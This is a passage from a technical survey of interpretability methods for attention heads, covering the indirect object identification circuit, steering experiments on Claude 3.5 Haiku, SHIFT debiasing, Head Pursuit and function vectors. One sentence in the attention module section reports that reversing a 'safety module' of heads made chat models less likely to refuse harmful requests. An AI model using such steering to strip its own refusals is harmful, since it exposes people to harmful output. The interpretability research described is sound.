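Kissane and colleagues used ablation to arrive at a prediction that they could test without the dictionary. They studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. If a text mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities with a softmax, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John".

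In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main stages:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. They also write a "positional signal" that points to the first "John".
2. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, copy this information to the end of the prompt. There it changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
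3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Nobody knew what the positional signal was. It could have been John's place in the text, for instance, or the distance between the two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues wrote the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction heads, as a sum of SAE features plus the SAE's reconstruction error. They set each feature to zero in turn at the second "John". Across 100 prompts, hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Removing the error had little effect by comparison.

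All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two of them matter when the repeated name first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third matters when it first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John". The features come mainly from induction head 5.5, which has the usual induction attention pattern in both cases, so that pattern alone would not have revealed the difference. The researchers inferred that the positional signal is whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

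They tested this without the SAE. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt. They scored the result on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference when those outputs are set to zero.

- In the first test, the altered prompt had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.
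- In the second test, the only change was from "and" to "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The first result is strong evidence against absolute position and distance as explanations, since the altered prompt changed both. The second rules out a general signal such as "this is the second name in the sentence", which would survive the change to "alongside". But the remaining 43% means these layers carry something useful that does not depend on "and". Part of it may be information that the name is repeated, which is still true in the altered prompt. The model may also treat "alongside" somewhat like "and".

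The researchers also used features to follow the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this path's contribution to the attention score for the second name. When the repeated name first appeared after "and", the signal reduced attention to it there. When it first appeared before "and", the signal increased attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer. Head 8.6 therefore seems to promote the right name in some prompts, although it is called an inhibition head. This part of the account relies on attribution, so it is less secure than the claim about "and".

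They could not trace the whole circuit in terms of features. Replacing attention outputs with their reconstructions left the logit difference roughly unchanged in layers 1 to 6 but reduced it in layers 0, 7 and 8. In later layers, the replacement increased the logit difference and disturbed the model's other predictions.

There is some evidence that larger models also detect the repeated name. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traced credit for the answer back to individual tokens in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, the first mention of the repeated name kept much more credit than the second. The method uses attribution alone, and this pattern does not establish whether the larger models also rely on "and".

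### Head loadings

To test a concept's effect on attention in a larger model, researchers must first choose which heads to change. Kamath and colleagues use the head loadings described earlier, which measure how much each head contributes to the link between two features. A loading is the product of the two feature activations, the head's attention weight and its OV strength, which is how strongly the OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction. For activations of 2 and 3, a head with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV strength of 0.4 has a loading of $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. A head with the same OV strength but an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.12.

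The calculation is manageable only if the features are in adjacent layers. Suppose two features are three layers apart and each layer has 12 heads. At each layer, information can pass through any head or bypass them all, so there are $13^3$, or 2,197, possible routes, before counting the positions in between. With an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, each link involves just one layer of heads. But links through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

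### Four interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to explain several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then tested the explanations by steering. They changed features only in the queries or keys of selected heads, not the values, so any effect on the answer had to start with a change in where those heads attended.

| Prompt | Usual answer | Feature changed | Side | New answer |
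|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text about Aunt Sally, ending in "Aunt" | Sally | "Name of aunt or uncle" reduced at "Sally" | key | Generic aunt names |
| "The opposite of 'petit' is", in French | grand | "Opposite" reduced | query | "petit" and synonyms such as "faible" |
| The year World War II ended, with three options | B (1945) | "Correct answer" reduced at B and added at A or C | key | Shifts towards A or C |
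| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Yes | "Yellow" reduced and "red" added | query | No |

In the Aunt Sally case, the intervention left the model unable to copy the particular name from the text. The model still predicted a suitable kind of name, so the intervention did not simply break its understanding of the sentence. This fits the explanation that the heads find "Sally" partly by looking for an aunt's or uncle's name.

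The French example supports an earlier guess that some heads turn a concept into its opposite. Reducing "adjective" features on the key side also weakened the right answer, though less than reducing "opposite" features on the query side. The heads apparently rely on both the request for an opposite and a suitable word to reverse.

For the multiple-choice question, Luger and colleagues interpret the matching query feature as representing that the model is about to answer such a question. The heads also tend to attend to correct answers in general, because the query-side bias interacts with the "correct answer" features too. The intervention shows that these features influence the choice, but it doesn't show how the model computes that 1945 is correct. Kamath and colleagues could not trace that step because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

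The yes-or-no question involves two sets of heads. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and write features for plausible properties, which lead to "Yes". Discordance heads do so when the two clash, and write features for discordant statements, which lead to "No". When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries, the concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more.

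Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could reverse the model's answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that the model may need several checks to succeed before it accepts a statement, but only one clear mismatch to reject it.

They found no clear evidence that the model first works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In these sums, query features for numbers spaced 5 apart interacted with "5" or "6" in the key, and again there was no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first. The arithmetic evidence comes from attention patterns and attribution, without an intervention like the one for the banana.

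The two types of head also differ in the eigenvalues of their QK matrices, which can be checked without a dictionary. When a query and a key both contain a direction with a positive eigenvalue, the match raises the score, and when the eigenvalue is negative, the match lowers it. The eigenvalues tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as expected if the former respond to agreement and the latter to disagreement.

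### Why many heads have to change

In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect this is because later heads compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start attending to it instead.

For example, suppose an early head adds 1 to the score for "Sally", and a later head adds 0.8 only if the early head is not contributing. Removing the early head lowers the score by only 0.2, because the later head adds 0.8. If researchers hold the later head's attention pattern fixed, removing the early head lowers the score by the full 1.

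When Kamath and colleagues held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. This supports their explanation, but they still had to change many heads. Some of these heads probably move the same information in parallel even during normal operation.

When the other patterns are held fixed, the experiment measures what the steered heads normally contribute. Letting those patterns change shows how the whole model behaves without that contribution, which matters more to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

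### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In earlier work, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*) used features to remove an unwanted influence from a classifier. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, then used gradients to find the features that most affected a behaviour and the links between them. They called the result a sparse feature circuit and included the reconstruction errors as separate nodes.

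The first test was on subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Attention then moves this information to the end of the clause, where other features promote the right form of the verb. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the features, because each error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information.

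Their method for editing a classifier is called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data. There were 67.
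2. Read examples of each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
3. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier is used.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with the features still removed.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy at predicting gender should be near chance (50%). The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

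| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, even though Marks and colleagues chose the features without using balanced data. Editing neurons worked less well, although the researchers did use balanced data to choose them. The labels people gave the features were therefore accurate enough to be useful. However, the researchers edited features from all parts of the model together, so the result doesn't show how much the attention features contributed. Their attention SAEs were also much less sparse than those of Kissane and colleagues, with about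 130 to 215 active features per token compared with about 20.

Later tests suggest that this kind of editing can work beyond a single small model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated it on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using a language model to identify the relevant features. Editing improved the biased classifiers in both models. With newer SAE designs such as TopK, a single SAE could work well, whereas the original method needed SAEs at many places in the model.

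*SAEBench* turned SHIFT into an automatic test and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. A related test checks whether removing the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. Both tests measure how completely a small group of features captures a concept, but they feed the edited activations directly to a classifier without running the rest of the language model. A good score therefore does not show that the features affect what the model writes. *SAEBench* also reports that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its eight tasks.

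### Conditions that differ from normal use

Most of the Haiku experiments concern a single prompt or a few close variants. A circuit that explains one prompt may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour, and heads often behave differently on ordinary text. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in the November issue of *Circuits Updates*, ran a broader test on 129 multiple-choice questions in a setting where the model often answered incorrectly. Steering one query-side feature in some middle-layer heads raised accuracy from 48% to 93%. This is better evidence that concepts control answer selection, but only for questions of one type.

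Attribution with fixed attention patterns also misses the main effect of removing the concept "name of aunt or uncle", which is that the heads attend elsewhere. A small attribution score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unimportant, unless the calculation includes queries and keys.

Reconstruction error limits both attribution and steering. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, yet deleting the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model's performance on the agreement task. Keeping the error during an intervention protects the model's normal behaviour, but the error may also contain part of the concept that researchers are trying to remove.

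Steering strengths are the hardest limit to assess. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's activation is never below zero, yet researchers often steer with negative values. Suppose a key feature normally adds 2 to an attention score. Removing the feature lowers the score by 2, but multiplying its activation by −2 changes its contribution to −4. The feature then reduces attention to the token, which it may never do in normal use. An effect that appears when the feature is removed is better evidence of its usual role than one that requires a large negative value.

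Kamath and colleagues varied the steering strength and found that the banana answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate values, which makes an artefact less likely. But no strength is natural for every text. *Many Are My Names* sets the strength from each feature's peak activation and acknowledges that this is a convention, chosen to make the effects readable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the effect of steering can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended. Testing several strengths on many prompts, with random directions of the same size as a control, would show how much of an effect depends on the concept and how much on the size of the disturbance.

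## Finding the heads for a concept chosen in advance

A researcher who has a concept in mind, such as country names or the French language, can look for the heads that carry it without training a dictionary, but has to specify the concept in some other way. One method uses a list of words, another uses a direction in the residual stream, and a third uses examples of a task.

### Head Pursuit

The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in a model's vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its row with the final residual stream, so every row is a direction with a ready-made label. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use these rows as a fixed dictionary for what heads write to the residual stream. Their algorithm describes one head at a time:

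1. Run the model on many prompts, and average the head's output over the tokens of each prompt.
2. Take the dot product of every row with each of these averages. Choose the row with the largest total, ignoring signs.
3. Find the combination of the rows chosen so far that best reconstructs the outputs.
4. Subtract the reconstruction and return to step 2 with what is left.

Suppose a head's outputs on two prompts are $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and the rows for "July", "June" and "red" are $(1, 0)$, $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0, 1)$. The totals are 5, 4.8 and 2, so the algorithm chooses "July". Removing the "July" direction from the outputs leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The totals are now 0, 0.56 and 2, so the algorithm chooses "red" next. An older method, the logit lens, takes the dot products for one prompt at a time and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It would rank "July" and "June" highest for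 both prompts, although their rows point in nearly the same direction.

In Mistral-7B, the top five tokens for head 25.14 on trivia questions were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The logit lens gave "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February" for the same head. Other heads had lists of nationalities or numbers.

To find the heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for words related to it. They rank each head by the share of the variation in its outputs that these rows explain. In the example, the squared lengths of the two outputs add up to 15, of which "July" explains 13 (87%) and "red" explains 2 (13%), so this head would rank much higher for months than for colours. The share does not depend on the size of the outputs, so a head can rank highly while adding little to the residual stream.

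The researchers tested their rankings by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 of the 1,024 heads noticeably reduced accuracy on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while accuracy on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens affected both kinds of question equally, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. For toxic language, the researchers had only an incomplete list of words, but reversing 32 heads still cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another.

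They also tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses a version of Mistral-7B to describe images. The table shows how many words for each concept remained in the model's captions after they reversed 16 heads. All figures are percentages of the original value, and the last column is a standard measure of caption quality.

| Concept | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads | Quality with Head Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
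| Colours | 18% | 76% | 115% | 91% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 123% | 132% | 98% |
| Quantity | 10% | 108% | 103% | 83% |

Reversing a head is a stronger change than removing it, because it subtracts what the head normally adds. The selection rule also favours heads that write along the rows for colour words, so reversing them directly lowers the scores for those words. The results show that a few heads can control a group of words, but they overstate how much these heads contribute in normal use.

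A related method needs no prompts. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) multiply a head's OV circuit by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. For the relation between countries and capitals, they count how often a country's capital is among its highest-scoring outputs. In one model, removing the heads with the highest counts reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%.

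### Attention module discovery

Some concepts, such as reasoning, are hard to capture in a list of words. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, describe the concept by a vector instead:

1. Obtain a concept vector $v$. It can be an SAE feature's decoder direction, or the average residual stream on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
2. Run the model on texts with the concept, and calculate the average cosine similarity between each head's output and $v$.
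3. Call the heads with the highest averages the concept's module. Most of their language modules have five heads.
4. Multiply the outputs of these heads by a single number $s$. Values above 1 strengthen the module, and negative values reverse it.

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If $v = (1, 0)$, a head that writes $(0.1, 0)$ has a similarity of 1, while a head that writes $(3, 4)$ has a similarity of 0.6. The second head adds 30 times as much along $v$ but ranks lower.

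For a chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Su and colleagues took directions for "French", "dog", "San Francisco" and "yelling" from Gemma Scope, so these four modules depended on a learned dictionary. The heads in the French module are all in later layers. Setting $s = -1$ reduced the share of French answers to 3,188 French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself, at the best strength found in a search, reduced it to 3.98%.

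The San Francisco module was less specific. When the researchers reversed it and asked for five cities in California, the model's list included New York City, London and Chicago. They suspect that the SAE feature has more than one meaning. Another possible reason is that the heads have several roles, and multiplying a head's output by $s$ affects all of them. Strengthening the modules was even cruder. The researchers used a factor of 10,000, and the model tended to repeat the concept.

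For reasoning, the concept vector was the average residual stream on 100 school maths problems. Strengthening the resulting module raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths test from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. Llama's gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 1,319, which could be due to chance, especially since the researchers chose $s$ by trying several values. They also did not subtract an average for other texts, so the vector may represent school maths problems in general rather than reasoning. Reversing a safety module made chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

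### Function vectors

Both of these methods choose heads by what they write. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, choose them by their effect on the answer. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", for instance, it should continue with "dirty". Their method has five steps:

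1. Collect prompts for a task that the model answers correctly, and calculate each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises. This is activation patching.
4. Average the rise over many prompts and tasks, and choose the heads with the largest averages. For GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they chose 10.
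5. For each task $t$, add up the chosen heads' average outputs from step 1:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{chosen}} \bar{a}_t^h$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. The chosen heads are the same for every task and only their outputs differ, so this procedure does not find separate heads for antonyms and plurals.

Each function vector was tested by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.

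| Model | No examples | With the vector added | Shuffled examples | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When completing text of the form 'The word "x" means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

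Most of the chosen GPT-J heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) likewise describes the two types of head as distinct but correlated.

The heads found also depend on how the prompt presents the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated the procedure with written instructions instead of examples. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the top 20 heads were the same for instructions and examples, compared with 7 in two smaller Llama models.

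### Heads that represent a concept in every format

If function vectors represent concepts such as "antonym", the vector for a concept should be similar whatever the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

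In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those for the same concept from multiple-choice questions. The vectors grouped mainly by question format.

The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to look for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for other pairs. The next table gives invented similarities for two heads on four prompts.

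| Pair of prompts | Shared concept | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open and antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Synonym, open and synonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonym, open and synonym, open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, multiple choice and synonym, multiple choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, open and synonym, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Synonym, open and antonym, multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

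Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible for this list, because its outputs are most alike when the concept is the same. Head B scores 0 because its outputs are most alike when the format is the same. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

The best heads by RSA were almost entirely different from the best heads by activation patching, although both kinds were in similar layers:

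| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two rankings are still related, however, because their top 100 heads overlap about three times as much as expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about 10 in the 8B Llama model and 2 in the 70B one.

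### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt has three examples of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gives a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and only 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors taken from prompts in each format. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

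| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from English open questions has the largest effect. The vector from French questions promotes the beginnings of the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The vector from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket before the letter of an answer. Concept vectors promote "sweet" in all three cases.

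The other tests generally showed the same pattern. Function vectors usually steered more strongly when their format matched the prompt's, and concept vectors changed the models' predictions more consistently across formats. Concept vectors from English prompts also steered a Spanish prompt towards Spanish antonyms, so they do not simply promote English words.

These results are compatible with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors still work when the layout of the examples changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the same for changes of wording, using vectors calculated from the whole residual stream. Antonym vectors for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.738 accurate with the wording they came from and 0.744 accurate with other wordings. Changing the language or adding answer options changes the prompt much more than rewording a question does.

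### Stable representation without a main causal role

A head can therefore represent a concept in a stable way without being a main cause of the model's behaviour. Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues also patched outputs from one format into prompts in another, in case patching within a format had favoured format-specific heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, this again identified some of the function vector heads but none of the top five concept vector heads.

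Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept vector heads detect a task that the function vector heads carry out, or are a backup that the model seldom needs. They suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task already present in the prompt, but that starting a task requires function vectors.

Activation patching could also miss some heads that affect the answer, because it restores one head at a time. If two heads affect the answer only when both carry the right information, restoring either one alone has no effect. Patching several concept vector heads together would test whether this happens.

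The comparison has other limits. The researchers used RSA to find heads that represent all seven concepts, so the method could miss a head that represents only antonyms. They also chose the number of heads and the steering strength using antonym prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number was one, so each vector in that model's steering tests came from a single head.

### Fixed and learned dictionaries

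Researchers can use either the unembedding matrix or an SAE to describe what a head writes. The unembedding matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary, however rare, while SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. The matrix is also fixed for a given model, whereas two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

The matrix has no entry for a concept that is not a token, such as the SAE feature for questions starting with "Which". Function vectors don't correspond to single tokens either. When Todd and colleagues converted them into scores for each token, the plural vector gave the highest scores to plural nouns, but the French translation vector gave them to meaningless fragments. They then built new vectors to match the scores of only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one. Matching all 50,000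 tokens gave 39.6%. A short list of words therefore misses much of what the full vocabulary captures about this vector.

A fixed dictionary comes with labels, whereas people or language models have to label an SAE's features from examples. But a token's row can have several meanings, since "May" can be a month or a verb. The label also describes what the head makes more likely, but not when. A head that copies "board" from earlier text and a head that predicts it after "chalk" can both match the row for "board", whereas an SAE feature can be active in one case and not the other.

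Fixed dictionaries work best for concepts that have a word, especially a single-token word. Elhelo and Geva had to leave out every pair containing a word longer than one token, so their coverage depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 130,000 tokens and GPT-2 about 50,000. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete keyword list can also lead to the wrong heads. Concept vectors made from example texts can represent concepts that have no word, but they include anything else the examples have in common.

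*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when researchers cannot name the concept in advance. Most of the poor results for SAEs come from tasks such as detecting or steering a known concept, for which simpler methods exist. This distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the search for heads fairly well, although Head Pursuit with the full vocabulary can also reveal that a head writes months when no one chose months in advance. The two approaches can also be combined. For the French module, Su and colleagues took a labeled direction from an SAE and then needed only about 100 texts to find the heads.
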